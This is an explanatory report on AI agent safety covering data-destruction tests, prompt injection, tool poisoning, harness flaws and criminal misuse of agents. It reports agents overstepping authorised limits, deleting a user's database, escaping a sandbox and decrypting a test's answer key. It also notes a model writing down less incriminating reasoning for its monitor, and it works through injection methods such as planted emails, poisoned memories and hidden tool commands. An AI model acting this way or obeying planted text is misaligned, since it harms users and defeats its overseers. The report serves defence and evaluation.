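OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published in July 2026, includes a test of accidental data destruction. The testers give a model a difficult task in a workspace where they have planted changes and data belonging to the user. One score measures how well the model avoids overwriting them. A second score also requires the model to complete the task correctly, because a model that did nothing would get a perfect score on the first.

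| Model | Avoids overwriting | Avoids overwriting and completes the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If these figures are shares of trials, Sol, the most capable of the three new models, overwrote protected data in about 17% of trials, compared with 12% for its predecessor. The test is meant to be hard, so neither figure estimates how often users lose data. Some of the difference may come from a change in OpenAI's method. It used to add cautious wording to the prompt in this test, but for GPT-5.6 it tried to train the caution into the model instead.

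To estimate behaviour in more realistic work, OpenAI cut off records of its staff's coding sessions partway and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue from the same point. Another model simulated the tools' responses, so no real systems were affected. An automated monitor then rated each continuation for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or uploading passwords to an unapproved service.

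Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI says the absolute rates were low. OpenAI found no cases at level 4, which covers only actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The simulation was fairly convincing. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real session from a pair, the model chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI also used the Hugging Face incident to design a test of whether a model oversteps its limits when its task is very hard or impossible. OpenAI reported that Sol, running without the released product's safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and that Astra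 never did.

This is a large improvement, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the monitor used for GPT-5.6 judged misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. If the Astra comparison used the same method, some of the fall in flags could reflect this difference rather than better behaviour. Second, the 0% result does not establish reliability in other settings, as OpenAI acknowledged when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after release.

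Comparing companies is even harder. The Frontier Model Forum says the industry still needs standard benchmarks for how reliably agents handle sensitive tasks when nobody is attacking them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation group METR, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Such lists can't replace benchmarks, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or how many tasks went well.

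### Better agents, larger accidents

OpenAI's results suggest that greater capability doesn't by itself make a model more or less overeager. Sol overstepped more than the less capable GPT-5.5, but Astra, the most capable of the three, overstepped less than Sol. Capability has a clearer effect on what an agent can do once it oversteps. A weaker agent at PocketOS might have failed to get past the credential mismatch and reported an error. The agent Crane used could search for a token, work out which command would delete a volume, and send it.

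Anthropic has seen similar resourcefulness in its own Claude models, which have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. One model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. A model without these abilities would have been safer in those cases but less useful to a programmer with a hard problem.

People also let agents do more as the agents perform better. A user who has watched an agent order cartridges correctly fifty times may let it handle the office's whole supply budget, where a single mistake could cost far more.

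### Making mistakes easy to prevent or undo

Clarifying questions work best against misreadings of the user's request. If the agent finds two people called Mike, it can ask which one the user means. It is difficult to decide when to ask. OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra to ask more readily when the answer could materially change the result, and warns developers that the model may therefore stop when users expect it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. The agent also has to notice that it is unsure, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database guessed without checking. Developers can handle some cases with ordinary software, for example by making the contacts tool return an error whenever a name matches more than one person.

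A preview can catch mistakes that the agent hasn't noticed. Railway lets its customers collect proposed changes, compare them with the current setup and discard any they don't want before anything takes effect. For the cartridge order, the preview should show the shop's basket itself just before payment, with the number of packs, the total price and any subscription. If the agent only summarised what it thought it had ordered, it would report four cartridges and the user would have no reason to object.

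Neither remedy catches everything, so actions should be reversible wherever possible. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its API so that a deleted volume remains recoverable for 48 hours. As Abdelwahab explains, the software schedules the deletion for later, and the customer can cancel it in the meantime. Railway's website already had this protection when the API lacked it, so developers should apply it to every route an agent might take. The agent also shouldn't be able to shorten the waiting period.

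An undo period only helps if someone notices the mistake before the period ends. OpenAI learned of three of the four incidents it published in October only two or three months after they happened. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the PocketOS deletion, so a 48-hour undo period would have been long enough in that case, but it could be too short for an agent that tidies a rarely used photo archive.

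Backups give people more time if the agent can't reach them. Crane argues that a copy stored in the same volume as the original shouldn't be called a backup, because whatever destroys the original will destroy the copy too. The same problem arises when an agent has access to both the user's files and the service that stores the copies.

Developers can also give an agent access to files without letting it delete them. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, offers three levels of access to a folder: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The third suits an agent that prepares expense reports, which must create and edit files but has little reason to delete any. An agent that can't delete a file may still be able to erase its contents, for example by blanking every cell in a spreadsheet. Keeping earlier versions of each file allows the contents to be restored.

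None of these measures helps once the wrong Mike has read the user's home address. The developer has to prevent irreversible mistakes like this one with fixed limits on what the agent may do, a request for the user's approval, or an automated check such as Anthropic's, which catches about 83% of overeager actions. For messages, a short delay can make sending reversible. If the email program holds the agent's message for ten minutes and shows the recipient's full name, the user has a chance to spot the wrong Mike before the message is sent.

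## Hidden instructions in the content an agent reads

An agent can also do harm by following instructions that an outsider put in the text it reads. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or document and waits for someone's agent to open it. The user may never see them.

### How one planted email works

Suppose an attacker wants people's receipts, which often show a name, a home address and part of a card number. The attacker sends thousands of people an email with the subject line "Your cartridge receipt". Most of it reads like a routine message from an office supplier, but in one paragraph the attacker asks any AI assistant handling the mailbox to forward recent receipts to an email address, supposedly to register a warranty.

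The planted email has no effect until a user asks an agent to reorder printer cartridges. The agent searches the mailbox for "cartridge", and the mail tool correctly returns both the real receipt and the planted email. The harness adds both to the prompt, which puts the attacker's paragraph in the same stream of text as the user's request.

If the model treats the paragraph as part of its task, it searches for other receipts and calls the mail tool to forward them. The harness runs these calls because the user has allowed the agent to read and send mail. The agent then orders the cartridges, tells Mike when they will arrive and reports that it has finished. Since the user gets the cartridges as expected, they have no reason to check the sent folder.

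The agent's log may not reveal the attack either. Anthropic points out that when a poisoned tool result causes an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect content before the model reads it, even though this slows the agent down.

OpenAI found a similar attack while testing the agent in its Atlas browser, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. A planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office message, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation instead. After a security update in December 2025, the agent detected the injection and asked the user what to do.

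Attack text can also reach agents by accident. After an internal security exercise, Anthropic's staff posted a working attack prompt in the company's Slack workspace to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text they could use to detect whether anything had picked up the prompt.

### From crude commands to office mail

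Early attackers could edit a Wikipedia article to include direct instructions to visiting AI agents, and models often followed them, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Newer models are less vulnerable to such commands, so attackers have turned to social engineering, the methods fraudsters use to deceive people.

One malicious email, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, looked like a friendly follow-up to a meeting about a company's restructuring. It listed ordinary tasks, such as finishing job descriptions and checking budgets with the finance department, alongside one to find an employee's name and address in the mailbox. It claimed that the reader's AI assistant had full authorisation to submit these details to a compliance system at a public web address. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time.

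The user's request made the attack easier. The user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails in depth and check every source that might have information about a new employee process, and an email about employees fitted that request well. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI advises users to give specific instructions instead of broad ones such as "take whatever action is needed". That advice helps, but the cartridge request is already quite specific and the agent still has to search the mailbox.

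The 50% figure comes from one email paired with one request, so it doesn't measure how often agents generally follow instructions hidden in emails. But attackers don't need a high average success rate, because once they find one email that works half the time, they can send it to many people.

### Injections stored in memory

An injection can outlast the task in which the agent read it. Suppose the planted email falsely states that the user's office has changed its cartridge supplier. The agent still places today's order with the old shop, because the receipt names it. But it then saves a note that the office now buys from the new supplier, which the attacker runs. Three months later the user asks for more cartridges, the harness loads the note into the prompt, and the agent goes to the attacker's shop.

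This is hard to detect because the email and the purchase are months apart. A filter that scans incoming mail on the day of the purchase will find nothing wrong, and the user may have deleted the email by then. The note in memory also doesn't show that the claim came from a stranger, so it looks like something the agent learned from the user.

According to Anthropic, the saved context of AI agents includes remembered facts, the instruction files that Anthropic's coding agent loads, the folders users share with agents, and the saved state of scheduled or long-running agents. An injection in any of these is loaded again each time the agent starts. Anthropic compares this to persistence in conventional hacking, where an intruder leaves something behind to regain access later. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that research teams demonstrated four kinds of attack on agents, including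 poisoned memory, within about ten days in July 2026.

Anthropic expects that developers will increasingly need classifiers that check saved context at the start of each session. The harness could also record where each memory came from, so that the agent never treats a claim in a stranger's email as the user's preference. Letting users inspect and delete memories also helps, but a planted note that names a cartridge supplier would look harmless to most people.

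Agents can also lose track of a text's origin within a single task. Some products use one agent to read outside content and summarise it for another. If the second agent trusts the summary more than it would trust the original page, it is more likely to follow any injected instructions that remain in the summary.

### Defences in and around the model

Developers can try to remove planted instructions before the model reads them, label the text so that the model treats it as untrusted, or train the model to ignore planted instructions. All three are model-based defences, so each fails some of the time.

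An input classifier is a separate model that looks for malicious instructions in incoming text. Google was adding such classifiers to Gemini in mid-2025, according to its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). It built them from a catalogue of real attacks, including some that outside researchers had reported through its vulnerability reward programme. If the classifier flags some of the files or emails used for an answer, the system removes them and answers from the rest. If it flags all of them, the system blocks the answer. In the cartridge errand, if the classifier worked, the system would drop the planted email and keep the receipt.

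A classifier can be small and fast because it doesn't have to do the agent's reasoning. But OpenAI has found that such filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks like the restructuring email. To recognise that email as malicious, a filter would need information about whether the meeting had taken place and whether the compliance system was real. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A stricter filter would catch more attacks but would also block more genuine mail, since colleagues often send each other instructions.

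In a simpler defence, which researchers call spotlighting, the developer puts special markers around or throughout outside text and tells the model to treat everything marked as information, never as a command. Google also surrounds the content with reminders to do the user's task and ignore any instructions found there. These methods need no retraining, but the markers and reminders are only text in the prompt, so the model can still follow a persuasive injection.

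Adversarial training builds resistance to hidden instructions into the model, so it works in every product that uses the model and needs no extra software. How well it works depends on the variety of attacks in the training data. A model trained only on crude commands may still follow instructions in a polite email about compliance.

In Google's automated red teaming, automated attackers write malicious emails. Google scores these emails by how often they work across a diverse set of conversations that the attacker knows nothing about, according to *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*. An email that extracts private information from only one particular conversation will score badly.

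OpenAI trained its automated attacker for Atlas by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from its successes and failures. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how the target agent would respond, including its reasoning and actions. Seeing the reasoning gives the developer an advantage over real attackers, who rarely have access to it. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again. It found strategies that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside reports had uncovered, and it could steer an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps.

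OpenAI has since developed GPT-Red, a model that earns rewards for making other models violate their higher-priority instructions. OpenAI then trains its products' models on the attacks GPT-Red finds. One technique, Fake Chain-of-Thought, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in an OpenAI office. It persuaded Vendy to cut its prices, cancel another customer's order, and offer a product worth over $100 for 50 cents.

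### Early defences against adaptive attackers

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. Much of the early research used static tests, which made defences look stronger than they were.

Google DeepMind showed this in its 2025 white paper on defending Gemini. It compared defences that other researchers had proposed with some of its own ideas. Three of them changed the prompt or the incoming text:

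- In-context learning adds examples of attacks and correct responses to the prompt.
- Spotlighting marks the outside text.
- Paraphrasing rewrites the outside text, so that wording the attacker has carefully tuned may lose its effect.

The others checked what went into the model or came out of it:

- A classifier looks for signs of an attack.
- Self-reflection asks the model to judge whether something has manipulated it.
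- A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds very improbable, such as the strings of gibberish that some automated attacks produce.

These defences greatly reduced the success of basic attacks. Google DeepMind then let its automated attackers adapt to each defence, and even the better defences, such as spotlighting and self-reflection, became much less effective. SecurityWeek reported that adaptation raised the attack success rate in 16 of 24 cases. A perplexity filter, for example, offers little protection once the attacker writes fluent English.

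Google DeepMind concluded that relying on static tests gives developers a false sense of security. It then trained Gemini 2.5 on its automated attacks, without significantly affecting the model's performance on normal tasks. This training caused the fall in attack success from 99.8% to 53.6% in the email scenario, so at least one adaptive attack still worked more than half the time.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, extended the finding to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. They broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. The title refers to the practical advantage attackers have because they can study a defence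 for as long as they like after its developer releases it.

Human attackers also succeeded in public contests run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes one contest in which every agent tested broke its rules. Participants caused 60,000 violations, about one for every 25 chats. Between 15% and 50% of attacks also worked on other models, so an attacker can often develop an injection on one company's agent and use it on another's.

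### Attack success rates since 2025

Models have become much more resistant since those studies. The clearest comparison comes from OpenAI, which used the same kind of GPT-Red test on two successive models. In August 2026 it reported that indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time on average. It reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resisted 99.79% of them, so the success rate fell about 18-fold to 0.21%. OpenAI also retired two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores.

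OpenAI both trains and tests its models against GPT-Red, so a model may do better on this test than against an attacker with a different style. Outside tests are therefore an important check. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan. But the model was roughly level with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on Anthropic's wider tests of malicious attacks.

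The table shows results for several models. "Repeated attempts" means that the attacker could keep trying and needed to succeed only once.

| Model and setting | Test | Single attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | Anthropic system card | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Anthropic system card | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200; 57.1% with added safeguards |
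| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan benchmark | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, using GPT-Red | 3.77% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, using GPT-Red | 0.21% | not reported |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reported rates as high as 92% for competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. VentureBeat compiled the Opus 4.6 figures from the model's system card of February 2026. In those figures, the model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but failed in more than one attempt in six when it operated a graphical interface. A company that tested only the coding agent would badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model shop on the web.

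The choice of attacks matters just as much. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in the United States and Britain, analysed a public competition in indirect prompt injection. Over three weeks, 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, including email assistants, shopping bots and coding agents. According to Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised*, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user.

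The participants made more than 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7%, about nine times as high as in the competition. The benchmark used attacks already known to be very strong, whereas the competition also counted failed experiments and required concealment. The difference between the two results for Opus 4.5 is larger than many of the differences between rival models, so figures from separate tests can't be used to rank models.

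### What a small rate means

Anthropic measured a 5–6% chance that at least one of 100 attempts by an adaptive attacker against Opus 4.7 would succeed. This is lower than the rate for a single attempt would suggest. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. We might expect an even higher figure for an adaptive attacker, who learns from each failure.

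Rounding may explain some of the gap. Anthropic gives the single-attempt rate as "roughly" 0.1%, and a true rate of 0.06% would produce about 5.8% after 100 independent attempts.

The other likely reason is that attempts are not independent. Some scenarios are much weaker than others, and an agent that resists one version of an attack will often resist the next. If 93 out of 100 scenarios are completely secure and each attempt on the other seven has a 1-in-70 chance of success, the average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%. But after 100 attempts on each, the attacker will have broken about three-quarters of the seven weak scenarios and none of the others, or about 5.3% of the total.

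The results for Opus 4.5 show the same effect, and here it is too large to come from rounding. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%. An average success rate can therefore hide a few very weak spots, and developers may gain more from finding those than from making a small improvement everywhere.

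The number of users harmed depends on how often agents encounter attacks as well as how often those attacks succeed. Suppose agents built on one model complete ten million tasks a day and one task in 10,000 involves a planted instruction, for a total of 1,000 attacks a day. About 38 would succeed at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.77%, and about two at GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21%. If attackers responded to the lower rate by planting 18 times as many instructions, which is easy to do by email, about 38 a day would succeed again.

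Successful attacks may also come in clusters. Millions of people use agents built on the same model, so a text that deceives one agent has a good chance of deceiving the others. If 10,000 agents opened an email that worked half the time, about 5,000 would follow its instructions, whatever the average success rate of attacks on the model. But a developer who spots the attack can update the model or its filters for every user at once, so the damage depends heavily on how quickly the developer notices.

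### Can anyone fully solve it?

In December 2025 OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and judged it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Nolan reported. The company was still optimistic that finding attacks early and responding quickly would keep reducing the risk. It wanted users to trust an agent as they would a capable colleague who knows about security.

The Decoder objected that the comparison with scams is misleading. People can learn to resist scams, which exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, but prompt injection works because of a technical flaw. Language models can't reliably distinguish a user's instructions from an attacker's. Only the developer can fix that flaw, and The Decoder thought the comparison shifted responsibility onto users, or at least made the failure seem acceptable. It doubted that agents could safely handle banking, confidential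 documents or automated shopping until someone found a solution.

Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that automated red teaming catches obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem. He argued that agents need much clearer boundaries on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow.

The Decoder is right about responsibility. A user can't retrain a model or see white text on a white page, and giving narrow instructions offers only limited protection. Some of the article's evidence was weaker than it seemed, though. It stated that targeted attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded more than three times out of ten, but that was the rate after ten attempts, and a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rates for newer models are far lower still.

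The comparison with scams also fits the newer attacks better than The Decoder allowed. If an engineer could make a model ignore every command in outside text, much as parameterised queries stopped SQL injection, the warranty email would fail because it depends on the agent obeying a stranger. But an email falsely stating that the office has changed suppliers contains no command, so it would still work if the agent believed it, and it might well fool a human assistant too. An agent has to believe some of what it reads, or it couldn't use the receipt. A complete technical fix for planted commands is therefore at least conceivable, but a complete defence against lies is not, for agents or for people.

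By March 2026 OpenAI was using the comparison to argue for firmer limits on agents. Its example was a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI recommends building the same controls for an agent that a human employee would have in its position. It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person could, but adds that using such a model won't always be feasible or affordable.

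This brings OpenAI close to what Eriksen asked for. They still differ on whether agents were ready for ordinary users in the meantime, and the answer depends on how much damage an agent could do. An attack success rate of 0.21% may be tolerable for an agent that can only reorder cartridges from one shop, but it would be alarming for one with access to a company's payroll. In high-stakes cases, developers need protections that still work after an attack has fooled the model, such as CaMeL and Chrome's action checker, which keep untrusted text away from the decision to act.

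## Harm that enters through tools and through users

An attacker who can't get a model to follow instructions planted in the text it reads can try to supply one of the agent's tools or persuade the user to give the harmful instruction, and sometimes the attacker is the user.

### Two risks in every connector

Suppose the cartridge shop offers a connector so that the agent can place orders without clicking through the shop's website. The connector is a program, so it may contain malicious code that steals passwords or copies files. It also returns text to the model, and that text can contain instructions. Anthropic notes that companies already have methods for checking the code. They can review it, verify the publisher's digital signature and "pin" one version so that updates don't arrive unannounced. These checks don't cover the text the connector will return once it is in use.

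According to the Frontier Model Forum, the risk from a tool depends on what data it can access, what it can change and whether it can communicate externally. These criteria work well for malicious code, but for planted instructions, the agent's other tools matter too. A connector that only looks up cartridge prices can do almost nothing on its own, but it could return an instruction to forward the user's receipts, which the agent could do with its mail tool.

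An attack can begin before the agent uses a tool, because the harness puts tool descriptions into the prompt. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a weather tool whose definition contains a hidden command telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and provide the user's location. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. The model reads the definition even if the user's request has nothing to do with the weather.

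A malware-free connector can also deliver malicious text. Anthropic gives the example of a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The connector passes every malware check, then loads a project's introductory README file, in which an attacker has written instructions. Similarly, the mail connector in the cartridge errand is working correctly when it returns the planted email. Anthropic therefore recommends scanning the results of network-connected tools as rigorously as web pages.

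### Vetting tools before and after approval

Some developers offer a directory of vetted tools and let users and businesses add others at their own risk. Vetting is easier for a tool that runs on the user's computer, because an expert can read the code, which stays the same until someone updates it. A remote tool runs on its supplier's servers, where the supplier or an intruder can change its behaviour after the user has approved it.

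Anthropic continues to review the connectors in its directory, but a harmful change could still reach users between reviews. For tools outside the directory, Anthropic advises a trial with fake data in an environment where a malicious tool could do little damage. For example, the user could give the shop's connector invented receipts and a payment card with no money on it. A trial can expose a tool that is already malicious, but a remote tool may be harmless during the trial and change afterwards, so narrow permissions are still necessary.

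Users may also misjudge which parts of a product the sandbox covers. Claude Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one. Anthropic at first ran local connectors there too, but moved them outside because they were hard to audit, prone to breaking when the virtual machine was updated, and in some cases needed to reach databases and other programs on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats these connectors like any other software the user chooses to install. A company's administrators decide which connectors to allow, and they can't rely on Cowork's sandbox to limit the damage from a bad one.

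### Chrome's warning about WebMCP

WebMCP, which Google is testing in Chrome, lets a website offer tools directly to an agent in the browser. The cartridge shop could provide an ordering function with a field labelled for the number of cartridges, so the agent would not have to work out whether a quantity box on the page refers to single cartridges or packs of four. But these tools load with the page, so the user cannot vet them first.

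On 9 June, Google (2026) warned developers about two kinds of attack. A malicious site can hide instructions in the names, parameters or descriptions of its tools. A trustworthy site's tools can also return contaminated output, such as a customer comment containing instructions. Agents in a browser often work in accounts where the user is already logged in, which increases the harm an attack can do.

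Google recommends that the agent's software reject tool responses above a set length and restrict the agent to websites relevant to the task. Unless a tool's description or label clearly states otherwise, the agent should assume that the tool changes something and that calling it may therefore require the user's confirmation. Google also recommends classifiers that scan tool descriptions and results, and a separate model that compares each planned tool call with the user's request.

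Google compares two ways of spotlighting, or marking outside text. Developers can put tags around the text, which adds little length, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can include it in the text and make the rest look trusted. Developers can instead convert the text to Base64, which encodes it as letters, digits and a few symbols. This prevents an attacker from inserting a recognisable tag, but it makes the text about 33% longer, and the model still has to decode it and ignore any commands it contains.

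In its companion advice to websites, Google (2026) asks them to label tools that return untrusted content, tools that only read data, and tools that take actions with serious consequences, such as booking travel or transferring money. These labels help a shop protect its customers from malicious instructions hidden in a review, but a dishonest shop could label its ordering tool "read-only", and an agent that believed the label might place an order without asking the user to confirm it. Developers should therefore not let a site's label switch off a safeguard unless they have another reason to trust the site.

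### Three flaws in the software around the model

Attackers can sometimes take over an agent without deceiving its model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. It used to read the project's settings before asking, and those settings could include a hook, which is a command that runs automatically. If a programmer downloaded a stranger's project to review it, the stranger's hook could run before the programmer answered.

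Anthropic received reports of three flaws of this type between mid-2025 and January 2026. Each fix was to wait for the user's consent before reading or running anything from the project's configuration. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project like an incoming request from the internet, even though the files are already on the user's computer.

The second flaw, BragJack, affected assistants in web browsers. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that researchers at Forever Security used an ordinary browser extension to hijack assistants in those four browsers and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension. Each assistant has a part in the browser that can do things such as view the screen or click, and a part on the company's servers that sends it instructions. The part in the browser accepts commands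 from a single trusted web page, such as Gemini's own site.

Extensions aren't supposed to control the browser, but many have permission to alter web pages, as ad blockers do. The researchers' extension combined this permission with one to change network traffic. It inserted code into the trusted page and sent commands from there, so the commands appeared to come from the company. The design error was to trust every command from that page when other software could alter the page.

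In Chrome, the extension could read files and turn on the camera and microphone but couldn't direct the agent, as it could in the other four products. Google fixed the flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed Edge in July. Forever Security is the only source for the findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. The attacks were demonstrations, with no known victims.

The attack works only if the malicious extension is already running in the victim's browser, which is realistic. Zanki (2026), in *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*, described extensions that stole cryptocurrency and passwords. The campaign affected 80,000 users, according to TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026). CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* reported a similar weakness that let any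 other plugin hijack the assistant. Trail of Bits attacked several browsers with built-in agents and, in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), blamed inadequate isolation and compared the results to attacks that web developers had spent years learning to prevent.

The third flaw was in Dialogflow CX, a Google platform on which companies build customer-service agents. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) explains that developers can add short programs, called Code Blocks, to an agent's conversations. Anyone with permission to edit one agent's conversation plans could run code on Google's servers. All the agents in a customer's project that used Code Blocks shared one environment there, and a Code Block could overwrite the file that ran the other agents' Code Blocks.

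Varonis replaced that file with a version that could copy conversations and insert fake login requests that appeared to come from the agent. An attacker could then restore the original Code Block, so the customer's console would look normal while the malicious version kept running. Customers couldn't see into the shared environment, and Google's logs didn't record the change.

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and completed the repair in June, and Varonis knows of no attacks that used the flaw. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) notes that the platform runs financial and health care assistants as well as customer support. The design error was that a permission that seemed to cover one agent also gave control over neighbouring agents. Separate environments, with system files that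 Code Blocks couldn't change, would have contained the damage. The Hacker News (2026) advises customers to check which people and accounts hold the editing permission.

Resisting every prompt injection would not have let the model prevent any of these flaws. The hook and the Code Block ran without the model's involvement, and BragJack's commands came with the company's authority. Developers need conventional security testing for the harness and the browser as well as injection tests for the model.

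### Users who are tricked

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an attacker could reach an agent through an employee. The researcher sent an employee a friendly "can you run this for me?" email with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step asked Claude to read a file containing credentials for Amazon's cloud service, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. When Anthropic tried the same prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

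The 96% rate is for a single prompt, but it is far above the success rates for indirect injection against recent models. Training a model to put the user's instructions first doesn't protect against harmful instructions in the user's own message, and a classifier that looks for actions the user didn't request won't flag actions the user did request. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

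Asking the employee to confirm might not have helped either, since the employee already believed the task was legitimate. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment work in such a case. Here, those limits would keep the credentials file out of the agent's reach and block the transfer with egress controls, which restrict where the environment can send data.

Criminals also trick people into using fake agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic login details for resale. Other criminals distributed password-stealing programs disguised as Claude Code. The real product's safeguards can't protect someone who has installed a counterfeit, so users should get their agent only from the developer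 or an authorised seller.

### Users who intend harm

Some users deliberately direct an agent to commit crimes. In November 2025, Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored group using AI to carry out largely autonomous attacks. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Its report covers only the most notable operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so these cases don't indicate how common such misuse is.

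In one espionage operation, which Anthropic links to Russia, agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it escaped detection. In another case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, started with one stolen developer token and gained full control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours.

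Agents can speed up fraud in a similar way. A Russian-speaking criminal ran what Anthropic calls a "fraud account factory", in which bots signed up for accounts on marketplaces and currency exchanges. The operation used paid services to solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out, read the confirmation emails automatically and got past identity checks. It then stored the verified accounts for later use.

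Models refuse many harmful requests. One Iranian attacker used free Claude accounts to build malware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, plainly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the attacker divided the work into smaller tasks over later sessions. The figure describes one attacker's requests, perhaps as few as ten, so it isn't a refusal rate for agents generally. The case also shows that a model can score well on tests that use only openly harmful requests and still help an attacker who asks for one piece at a time.

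### Judging a series of actions

Safeguards against deliberate misuse have to consider how requests fit together. A login page and a script that forwards form contents to a chat account are each harmless alone, but combining them and putting an antivirus company's name on the page makes a tool for stealing passwords.

Suppose a fraudster uses an agent to buy printer cartridges with stolen cards for resale. Each order looks normal on its own, but thirty orders on thirty cards to one address look suspicious. The developer can detect this pattern with a simple rule that counts cards per address. If the fraudster uses many addresses, the developer may need a model that reviews the whole session for signs of fraud, such as the agent trying one card after another until the shop accepts one.

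The review may have to span several sessions and accounts. The Iranian attacker's accounts belonged to 16 separate organisations, each with a single operator. When Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, it summarised each account's activity as a whole. It found that high-risk users now stood out by how they organised AI and other tools into a larger operation, rather than by their technical skill. Anthropic then updated its classifiers and its probes (detectors that read signals inside the model) to look for high-risk patterns of behaviour.

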